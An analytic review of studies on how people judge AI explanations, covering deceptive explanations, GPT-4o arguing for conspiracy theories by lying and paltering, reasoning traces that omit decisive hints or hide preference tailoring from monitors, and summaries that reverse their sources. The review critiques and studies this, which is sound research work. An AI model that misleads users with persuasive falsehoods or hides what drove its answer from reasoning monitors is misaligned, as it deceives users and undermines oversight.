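Both accounts could be partly right, and the main experiment can't distinguish between them. A better design would have some people rate one response and others rate two side by side, all on the same scale and free to give equal ratings. If the gap in ratings between false and ordinary explanations grew when people saw both, ranking alone could not be the cause.

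### When comparison misleads

A difference that is easier to see in a comparison may not matter. Most buyers of a CD changer don't know whether they could hear the difference between 0.003% and 0.01% distortion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), warns that people may ignore an important characteristic when they evaluate options separately and give too much weight to an unimportant one when they evaluate them together. A seller who knows this can show the product alone or beside others, whichever favours it.

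Style sways model judges more when they compare responses directly than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses a model judge preferred, rewrote the other to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the responses directly and in about 9% when it scored them separately. In a second test, the only criterion was whether the responses followed their formatting instructions. Both followed all of them and differed only in style. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but direct comparisons produced a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the judges could declare one. Separate scores may be more stable partly because they are less sensitive, since a judge that gives most responses the same score has few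 preferences to flip. People may also respond to style differently from the four models that served as judges.

People sometimes choose a response they know is false. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, ran four online experiments with 300 participants, who each chose between five pairs of ChatGPT responses. In the first two experiments, both responses in a pair had the same content, but one marked true statements in bold and crossed out false ones. In the other two, ChatGPT admitted in one response that it might not know about a recent event, and in the other it gave a false answer, which the instructions identified as false.

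| Choice between | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marked and unmarked text | 74 | 60.1% chose unmarked |
| The same, then judging whether a sentence was true | 75 | 51% chose unmarked |
| Admitted ignorance and a false answer | 71 | 69.6% chose the false answer |
| The same, then judging whether a sentence was true | 80 | 68.25% chose the false answer |

In the second and fourth experiments, participants who misjudged the sentence had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. This gave them a reason to want the markings, and the preference for unmarked text was no longer significant.

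Participants who preferred unmarked text may have been choosing it for its appearance rather than its falsehood. They described it as neater, and crossed-out text is unpleasant to read. The statistical evidence for this preference is also weaker than reported, because the researchers counted five choices from one person as if they came from five people. In the worst case, where each person made the same choice all five times, the p-value in the first experiment rises from 0.00008 to about 0.08. The evidence that participants preferred false answers over admitted ignorance remains strong after the same correction, with p at about 0.001.

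In the fourth experiment, people who had chosen the false answer correctly judged whether the sentence was true 85% of the time. In their feedback, participants also rated accuracy as more important than confidence. But they were asked only which response they preferred, and someone who prefers a false answer on a screen may not believe it or act on it.

A more obvious falsehood could make a subtler one look credible by comparison. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, tested this with 540 people, who each searched for answers to one of three questions about COVID-19 treatments. The search results were web pages, not model responses. For some participants, each page of results included a false article and a decoy, a more blatantly false article on the same subtopic. For others, an unrelated article replaced the decoy. Participants rated the credibility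 of each article they opened from 1 to 5.

| Participants and topic | False article's rating without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, blood pressure drugs | 3.95 | 3.98 |
| Everyone, hydroxychloroquine | 3.68 | 3.62 |
| Everyone, monoclonal antibodies | 3.96 | 4.01 |
| Opened the decoy first, blood pressure drugs | 3.95 | 4.44 |
| Opened all of the first three articles, monoclonal antibodies | 3.62 | 4.03 |
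| With prior knowledge, hydroxychloroquine | 3.43 | 3.97 |
| Without prior knowledge, hydroxychloroquine | 3.97 | 3.40 |

The decoy made no significant difference on any topic when Liu and He included everyone. Of the twelve subgroup results they tested, only the four in the table were significant, and in one of these the decoy made the false article less credible. The largest apparent benefit to a false article among people who opened the decoy first is also uncertain. Those people chose to open it, and the rating without a decoy is the same as for everyone, so the researchers seem to have compared a self-selected part of one group with the whole of the other. The decoy affected model judges more consistently. GPT-4o rated the false articles higher on all three topics when a decoy was present and it had access to its own earlier ratings.

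## How explanations change belief in right and wrong answers

People usually see a single answer with a single explanation. The explanation can then help them judge the answer only if explanations of right answers tend to be more convincing than explanations of wrong ones. If so, people's acceptance of right answers increases more than their acceptance of wrong ones, and their discrimination improves. If both kinds of explanation are equally convincing, people accept more right and wrong answers alike, and only their acceptance bias changes.

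### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University tested how several kinds of explanation affect people who can't check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and showed each one eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a hard entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes. The participants had enough schooling to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right.

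The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

| Group | What participants saw with the problem |
|---|---|
| Answer only | R1's answer |
| Reasoning trace | The full text that R1 wrote before its answer |
| Summary | The trace, condensed to under 250 words by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model |
| One-sided explanation | Up to 250 words on why the answer was correct |
| Two-sided explanation | Up to 250 words on why it might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not |

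A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations. For the one-sided ones, V3 was prompted to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. V3 received only the problem and R1's answer, so it could not report how R1 had reached that answer.

The acceptance rates below come from the study, and d' and c follow from the formulas for discrimination and acceptance bias:

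| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people who saw two-sided explanations. These two groups differed mainly in their bias toward accepting answers, which was stronger among people who saw traces. Among people who saw two-sided explanations, it was about the same as among people who saw no explanation. These results don't support the paper's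 conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Compared with the answer alone, two-sided explanations, summaries and, by a very small margin, traces all led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, although the paper describes two-sided explanations as the only kind that did both. One-sided explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points, but they were the only kind that also increased acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points. Kim and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions.

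The false trust rate has a similar problem. According to the paper's introduction, traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In the results, however, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high rate to participants' limited knowledge. That is reasonable, but every kind of explanation they tested was still associated with less false trust than the answer alone.

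Which kind of explanation is more useful depends on how often the model is right. In this study, where half the answers were wrong, readers of traces and readers of two-sided explanations both judged about 60% of answers correctly. If their acceptance rates stayed the same with a model that is right 90% of the time, readers of traces would judge 72% of answers correctly and readers of two-sided explanations 66%, because readers of traces accept more answers. With a model that is wrong 90% of the time, the figures would be 49% for traces and 55% for two-sided explanations. Even with the more accurate model, a person might prefer two-sided explanations if they consider accepting a wrong answer much worse than rejecting a right one.

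### How much a hundred judgements can show

Each acceptance rate in the study is based on about 100 judgements. The percentages imply 96 judgements in each of the answer-only and two-sided groups, which would mean that the analysis included 24 people from each. The 95% confidence interval for a single rate extends roughly ten points on either side of it, so the acceptance rate for wrong answers after two-sided explanations could plausibly be between 37% and 57%. Most of the gaps between groups are smaller than this uncertainty.

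The appendix reports two significant results from a regression that allows for differences between participants and between problems. Participants judged more answers correctly with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted more wrong answers after one-sided explanations than after two-sided ones (p = 0.017). But simpler comparisons in the same appendix are inconclusive. Overall accuracy differed by 7.3 points between two-sided explanations and the answer alone, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The interval for the difference in wrong answers accepted also included zero.

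The regression's confidence intervals appear too narrow. The appendix gives an odds ratio of 0.72 for the difference in accuracy, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.97. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. With 192 judgements in each group, the interval should run from about 0.48 to 1.07, even if every judgement had come from a different person. Judgements by the same person are usually related, which would widen it further.

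The differences in discrimination are uncertain too. Compared with the answer alone, d' was 0.42 higher with a trace (95% interval about −0.09 to 0.93) and 0.38 higher with two-sided explanations (−0.13 to 0.89). These intervals treat the judgements as independent. The study would have needed about 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.38. The 14.6-point rise in acceptance of right answers with a trace would just reach significance under the same assumption, but it is the largest of many differences one could have picked out.

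The choice of problems adds more uncertainty. Four of the eight problems were the same for all participants, so half of all judgements concerned the same two right answers and two wrong ones. If R1's trace for one of those wrong answers contained an obvious mistake, that trace could noticeably change the result for its whole group.

Participants also rated how well they knew each problem. When they said they could not solve it, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly after seeing the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, and between 56.7% and 58.9% with each of the other three explanation types. The trace led to the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust. When participants thought they might solve the problem with more time, they were most accurate with two-sided explanations, judging 64.0% of answers correctly. These subgroups are smaller than the full groups, so the ranking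 of explanation types within them is even less certain.

### Explanations that readers found helpful

After each judgement, participants in the four groups with explanations said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations, 72% of two-sided ones, 64% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. The traces were rated lowest, although they were the only texts R1 had produced on the way to its answer. The one-sided explanations, rated highest, were written by another model that had only been told to defend the answer. The ratings seem to have measured how plausible the text was, and they give no evidence that it was faithful.

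The published percentages make it possible to work out how many answers people accepted, depending on whether they had found the text helpful:

| Text | Helpful: right answers accepted | Helpful: wrong answers accepted | Not helpful: right answers accepted | Not helpful: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |
| Summary | 55 of 66 | 44 of 62 | 11 of 34 | 7 of 38 |
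| One-sided explanation | 66 of 84 | 49 of 82 | 8 of 16 | 9 of 18 |
| Two-sided explanation | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. Readers of traces therefore told right answers from wrong ones mostly when they found the trace unhelpful. Two-sided explanations showed the opposite pattern. People who found them helpful accepted 73% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, while those who did not find them helpful accepted about half of each.

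This comparison can't show that finding a trace helpful caused people to accept the answer. People judged the answer before they said whether the trace was helpful, and someone who had just rejected an answer may have been reluctant to call its reasoning helpful. People who found a trace helpful may also have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

Two-sided explanations may work because real faults are easier to find in a wrong answer. In the example from Palod and colleagues, R1 had correctly solved an integral, and the case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who noticed that R1 had made none of them might have become more confident in the answer. With a wrong answer, V3 might have pointed to an actual error, but the study did not measure how often it did. Weak objections could also lead people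 to reject a right answer.

Palod and colleagues compare their two-sided explanations to the contrastive ones used earlier by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), who studied people checking factual claims with a model's help. The 2024 paper is titled after its main finding, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*.

### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

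In the exam study, V3 defended wrong answers without being told that they were wrong. Other researchers have had models argue for falsehoods on purpose. An early experiment of this kind, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), tested 1,192 people. About half rated news headlines, and the others rated trivia statements. The version published in 2025 covers only the 589 people who rated headlines.

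The explanations came from GPT-3, a model that is now far out of date. For each headline, true or false, the researchers had it complete both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." They selected the most relevant results, checked the facts and logic, and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. For a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland, the deceptive explanation was that he had visited troops only in Germany.

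Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise the rating. Half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others saw the label with an explanation. The coefficients of the researchers' regression give these average ratings after the feedback:

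| Statements | Honest label | Honest label and explanation | Deceptive label | Deceptive label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

A deceptive label alone had a large effect on beliefs about headlines. Compared with an honest label, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. The paper gives the second figure as 1.72, but this coefficient is the difference between the label's effects on true and false headlines. Adding a deceptive explanation moved beliefs another quarter of a point in each direction, enough that people rated false headlines as slightly more credible than true ones.

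For trivia, deceptive explanations did not add significantly to the effect of the label. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia, so they accept a label without needing reasons. Labels did affect belief in trivia more than belief in headlines, which fits this idea, but the experiment did not test it.

The trivia half also contains labelling errors. One figure shows "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and presents the correct explanation, that flight recorders are bright orange, as deceptive. The full list of statements labels both correctly, so the error is probably confined to the figure. However, the same list swaps the words "true" and "false" in the feedback on a statement about where Bugatti cars are made. If participants saw that version, the "deceptive" feedback gave them the correct label for this statement.

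### Were the deceptive explanations more persuasive?

Danry and colleagues also compared how far people changed their ratings after deceptive and honest explanations. This analysis measured the size of the changes, not their frequency, although the paper's title includes the words "more often". For false headlines, the average change was 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. For true headlines, the averages were 0.54 and 0.94, respectively. Both differences were significant, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

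Much of the difference may be due to how far people's ratings could move. The average changes and final ratings imply that people first rated false headlines at about 2.0 and true ones at about 3.25. An honest explanation of a false headline could therefore lower the average rating by only one point before it reached the end of the scale, while a deceptive one could raise it by three. As a share of the available distance, honest explanations moved ratings of false headlines more than deceptive ones did (39% against about 23%), but deceptive explanations moved ratings of true headlines more (about 42% against 31%). Whether deceptive explanations of false headlines were more persuasive therefore depends on whether one measures the change in points or as a share of the available distance.

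The researchers classified half of the honest explanations as logically invalid, meaning that the label didn't follow from the reason given. For example, GPT-3 supported the true headline about troops in Poland by stating that Biden had been in Poland in March, which doesn't show that he visited any troops. The experiment compared deceptive explanations only with GPT-3's honest ones, and a skilled fact-checker might have made a stronger case for the truth.

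Invalid logic seemed to weaken deceptive explanations of false headlines. The average rating was 2.58 after a valid explanation and 2.35 after an invalid one. One invalid explanation, for a false headline about Anthony Fauci winning the Nobel Peace Prize, was that he had been honoured for his research on HIV. For true headlines, validity made almost no difference. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but their evidence is thin because it comes from only eleven false headlines, four with valid deceptive explanations and seven with invalid ones. Each headline had just one deceptive explanation, so people may have doubted those seven because the headlines themselves, such as one about Dick Cheney being hanged at Guantánamo Bay, were less believable.

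Another analysis in the preprint is consistent with the result on logic. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how true each deceptive explanation would seem to people and how well it would seem to support the label. Apparent support predicted how much people believed the label, but apparent truth was not a significant predictor. Readers can judge from the text whether a reason supports a conclusion, but they often can't tell whether the reason is true. The scores were GPT-4's guesses about human readers, so the result is only suggestive.

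People who reported more trust in the AI system were more affected by deceptive labels. For false headlines, the label's effect was about 0.35 points larger for each additional standard deviation of trust. But trust did not predict how much an explanation added to that effect. This would make it hard to predict from a trust rating who will be misled by a false explanation.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

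A fairer comparison between true and false arguments would start from beliefs near the middle of the scale, where people have about as much room to move in either direction. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used this design in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers included only people with ratings between 25 and 75. Participants then exchanged up to ten messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against the theory.

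The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard model. The researchers allowed the model to lie and invent evidence in both experiments. In the third, the standard model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A separate AI system with web search rated the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Accuracy of claims, for / against |
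|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 / 79 |
| Standard model | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 / 89 |
| Told to be truthful | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 / 91 |

When the model could lie, it was on average about as effective at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. But in the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it.

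People also liked the model better when it promoted the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 when it argued against the theory, and considered it more collaborative and informative. Their general trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after arguments for the theory and by 0.37 after arguments against it, so a larger rise in trust did not mean that people had been better informed. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against a theory was challenging their judgement.

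Instructing the model to be truthful made its arguments for conspiracy theories much less effective and left its arguments against them about as effective as before. This was partly because the model didn't really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and in those, people's belief fell by 14.4 points on average. The average across all the conversations was a rise of 4.8 points, so belief must have risen by about 8 points in the rest, roughly two-thirds of the effect that the standard model had when it could lie. The paper describes the effect in these remaining conversations as 67% smaller, but that figure seems to be the share that remained.

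These results help explain why false arguments might do well in some studies and worse in others. A model that argues for a conspiracy theory can invent documents or pick out suspicious facts, which the reader cannot check during the conversation. A derivation of a wrong exam answer must contain a mistake or skip a step, and a reader who remembers some school mathematics may notice it. This could be why one-sided explanations in the exam study raised acceptance of right answers more than three times as much as acceptance of wrong ones, although the sample was too small to be sure of that difference.

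The experiments on conspiracy theories measured belief immediately after the conversation, so they can't show how long the effect lasted. After that rating, the researchers told everyone who had heard arguments for a theory that the model might have misled them, and a second chatbot corrected its false claims. When these participants rated their belief a third time, it had fallen by 17.7 points in the first experiment, to below where it had started. People may have changed their ratings partly because of the researchers' warning, which people misled outside an experiment usually don't get.

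People were misled even when the claims they read were mostly accurate. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments among the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. The researchers attribute this to paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, for example by leaving out context or placing unrelated facts side by side. Someone could check each claim in such a conversation, find nearly all of them true, and still come away with a false belief.

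## What readers miss in a model's written reasoning

A reasoning trace can omit what decided the model's answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it. The trace can still help readers check the answer. In the exam study, people who saw a trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer. But someone who wants to predict how the model will answer the next question also needs to know what the trace omitted.

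### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To detect such omissions, researchers usually ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace would mention the hint. The Canberra explanation about Parliament would fail this test.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's included an acknowledgment of the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used similar hints on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models changed their answers in about a third of the runs that included one of the five written hints, for a total of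 10,276 switches.

Young used two methods to measure whether a trace acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 read each trace and judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, any trace that contained certain keywords, such as a reference to the professor, counted as acknowledgment, and a panel of three models judged only the remaining traces.

| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, keywords first |
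|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results of the keyword search and Claude's judgement differ most for the professor's opinion. A trace can mention that opinion and then argue for the answer on other grounds, which satisfies the keyword search without showing the reader that the opinion was decisive. By Claude's judgement, the overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not reliably score higher.

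The result depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues, but 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the method. Young suggests that the newer study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the model may have changed since the first study.

Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Young's sixth hint, which contained no text and only moved the target answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in about 6,000 runs. If all of these happened by chance, a similar number of the 650 switches after the earlier-conversation hint could have too. The acknowledgment rate among switches the hint caused would then be about half, rather than 35.5%.

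People who read only the final answer learn much less about the hint than people who also read the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search for the hint in the trace and answer of 10,506 switches. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%.

A model can also pick up cues that the user never typed. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested subjects, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's preferences. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, as it would if an assistant looked up the user's email. It either stated the preference or was raw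 material, such as messages or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers measured how often the reasoning trace stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference.

All 15 models stated this intention less often when they had to infer the preference. They also stated it less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

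However, some of the matching answers may have been coincidences. Each question came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would match half of them. Across the four conditions, the models matched between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue, but this only reduces the problem.

Fewer figures have been published for the most capable models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. It looked for five indicators of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, including scores on a range of faithfulness tests. None of the companies reported all five. OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra,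 which can also do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, though still legible and informative.

### Summaries that change the source

Models can misreport documents as well as their own reasons. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The documents in each pair were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models generally treat as true in one version and contradicted it in the other. They asked 22 models and training versions of models to summarise the documents. Every one reported the contradicting claim accurately less often than the agreeing one, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points.

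Readers would notice some of these failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but its most common failure on safety-related topics was openly refusing to write the summary, which it did for 46.6% of the contradicting documents. On the same topics, one version of Tulu 3, an open model, reported the opposite of the source without warning in 46.9% of its summaries of contradicting documents. A reader who relies on the summary instead of reading the document has no way to notice this reversal.

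Such reversals may be much rarer with ordinary text than with the test documents, which presented each false claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. When Zahraei and colleagues used real social media posts containing health misinformation, they found two reversals in 4,592 responses. The models more often weakened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "alleges". Asking the models to reason first did not reliably expose the changes. When GPT-4o misreported a source, its reasoning most often discussed the structure or style of the summary and never discussed whether the claim was true.

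### Which sentence made the difference?

Readers may misunderstand a trace even if it omits nothing. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a trace a later one depended on. They found the dependencies by removing sentences:

1. Choose a target sentence in the trace.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep everything else before the target.
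3. Have the model write the next sentence again, with randomness turned off.
4. Have another model score how similar the new sentence is to the original.

A target sentence depends on an earlier sentence if removing the earlier one, while keeping the question and all the other preceding sentences, changes the meaning of what the model generates next. The researchers counted a similarity score of 2 or less out of 10 between the two outputs as a change in meaning and 8 or more as no change. They discarded scores in between.

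They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school mathematics problems, all of which the models had solved correctly. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants chose between four earlier sentences:

- A asks whether James is doing sprints.
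- B restates the problem, including the 60 metres.
- C is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D proposes to start by understanding the components.

The correct answer is C. Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. B is the natural choice because it contains the number, but deleting it made no real difference, probably because the model could still get the length of a sprint from the original problem.

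Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions, with a bonus for the best scorers. They were shown how the replacement sentence began. On average they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those who already knew about reasoning traces.

The average combines two very different results. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. There were only about 25 questions per model, so a different selection could have changed both figures noticeably.

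Participants were often wrong even when many of them agreed. On 25 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, and that choice was correct 40% of the time, according to the paper's results section. The abstract of the latest version gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions. In one of these questions, a model had worked out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this sentence depended on the calculation of the discounted price, but it depended on the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight to stating the total.

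*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to show how text can help a model without fully explaining its answer. You are solving a problem on a whiteboard, but your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add only one word each time. You would write whatever helped you continue, perhaps in abbreviations that only you understood, and leave out most of the work in between. Someone reading the board could easily misinterpret it. A language model also writes one small piece at a time, and anything else it carries forward can be recomputed from the text. The analogy is not evidence that models write in a private code.

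Participants could fail the sentence test without being deceived. The traces contained no claim that any particular sentence mattered, and participants had to choose one even if they had no idea. The test also detects only the effect of removing a single sentence. If the 60 metres appeared in two places the model could read, deleting either would change nothing, even if the model normally used both. A participant who chose B was wrong about the effect of deleting it, but not necessarily about where the number came from. And the researchers measured changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer.

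No one had instructed or trained the models to mislead readers about these dependencies, so the traces were not deceptive in the sense used here. Misreading them could still have consequences. If a trace quotes a safety rule and the model then declines a request, a supervisor may conclude that the rule caused the refusal and will do so again. But the model might have refused without the rule, or might ignore it next time.

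### Errors that readers can find

People do much better when the fault is in the text itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park and colleagues showed 800 people one response each. Each response contained step-by-step reasoning about a picture and a short description of a social situation, then a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers put a fault in some of the reasoning by removing an important step, making one sentence contradict another or adding a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Half of the verdicts disagreed with the labels in the dataset the situations came from.

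Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7:

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Trust, verdict matches label | Trust, verdict differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 3.10 | 1.55 |
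| Fabrication | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 3.02 | 1.43 |

This is a better test of one-at-a-time viewing than the headline survey, because participants had no other response to remember. Their trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or fabrication, and by 0.37 points when it lacked a step. When the reasoning was clean, 15.5% of people still reported an error. With that as the false alarm rate, their ability to tell flawed reasoning from clean reasoning (d') was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for fabrications and 0.75 for omissions.

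The order of the questions may have made these differences larger. Everyone had to say whether there was an error before rating their trust, whereas a chatbot doesn't ask its users to look for errors. Someone who had just reported a contradiction would also have found it awkward to give a high rating.

Whether the verdict matched the label affected trust more than errors in the reasoning did. People trusted self-contradictory reasoning with a matching verdict (3.10) more than clean reasoning with a differing one (1.97). Omissions had a small effect on average. They lowered trust by 0.73 points when the verdict matched the label but made no difference when it didn't, perhaps because trust was already close to the bottom of the scale.

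People were also more likely to report an error when the verdict differed from the label. They reported one in 27% of the clean reasoning when the verdict differed and 4% when it matched. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants took their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of a fault in the reasoning. That isn't always a mistake, since reasoning that leads to the wrong verdict may have a weakness outside the researchers' three categories.

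Participants who missed a planted error rated their trust at 3.12, almost the same as for clean reasoning, while those who found one rated it at 1.99. Participants were not randomly assigned to notice or miss errors, and those who already agreed with the verdict may have looked less carefully. Still, the result is consistent with errors lowering trust mainly when readers notice them.

The researchers also varied the wording, using phrases such as "it is evident that" in a confident version and words such as "might" in a hedged one. People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident responses, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. Trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral wording, and slightly lower, at 2.56, for hedged wording.

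The paper describes this as confident wording suppressing error detection. But the percentages seem to include reasoning without errors, because people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed reasoning. So some of the decrease could be a drop in false alarms. Confident wording may have made people less inclined to report any error, without making real errors harder to recognise.

Six AI models that can read both text and images had similar difficulties. They detected between 70% and 94% of contradictions and between 50% and 88% of fabrications, but only 30% to 68% of omissions. A further test showed that the instructions mattered a great deal for omissions:

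| Instruction to the model | Omissions found | False alarms on clean reasoning | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Look for any of three defined types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Check especially for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

Defining the types of error made the model better at finding omissions. The special instruction about missing premises helped it find a few more but mostly increased false alarms, and the model then flagged half of the clean reasoning. The human participants answered only a general question about errors, so they might also have found more omissions if told what to look for.

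Omissions were also the most common fault in the reasoning that these six models wrote themselves. The paper says omissions accounted for 56% to 68% of this reasoning. But a separate check found an error of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's reasoning, so the higher figures may be shares of the errors rather than of all the reasoning.

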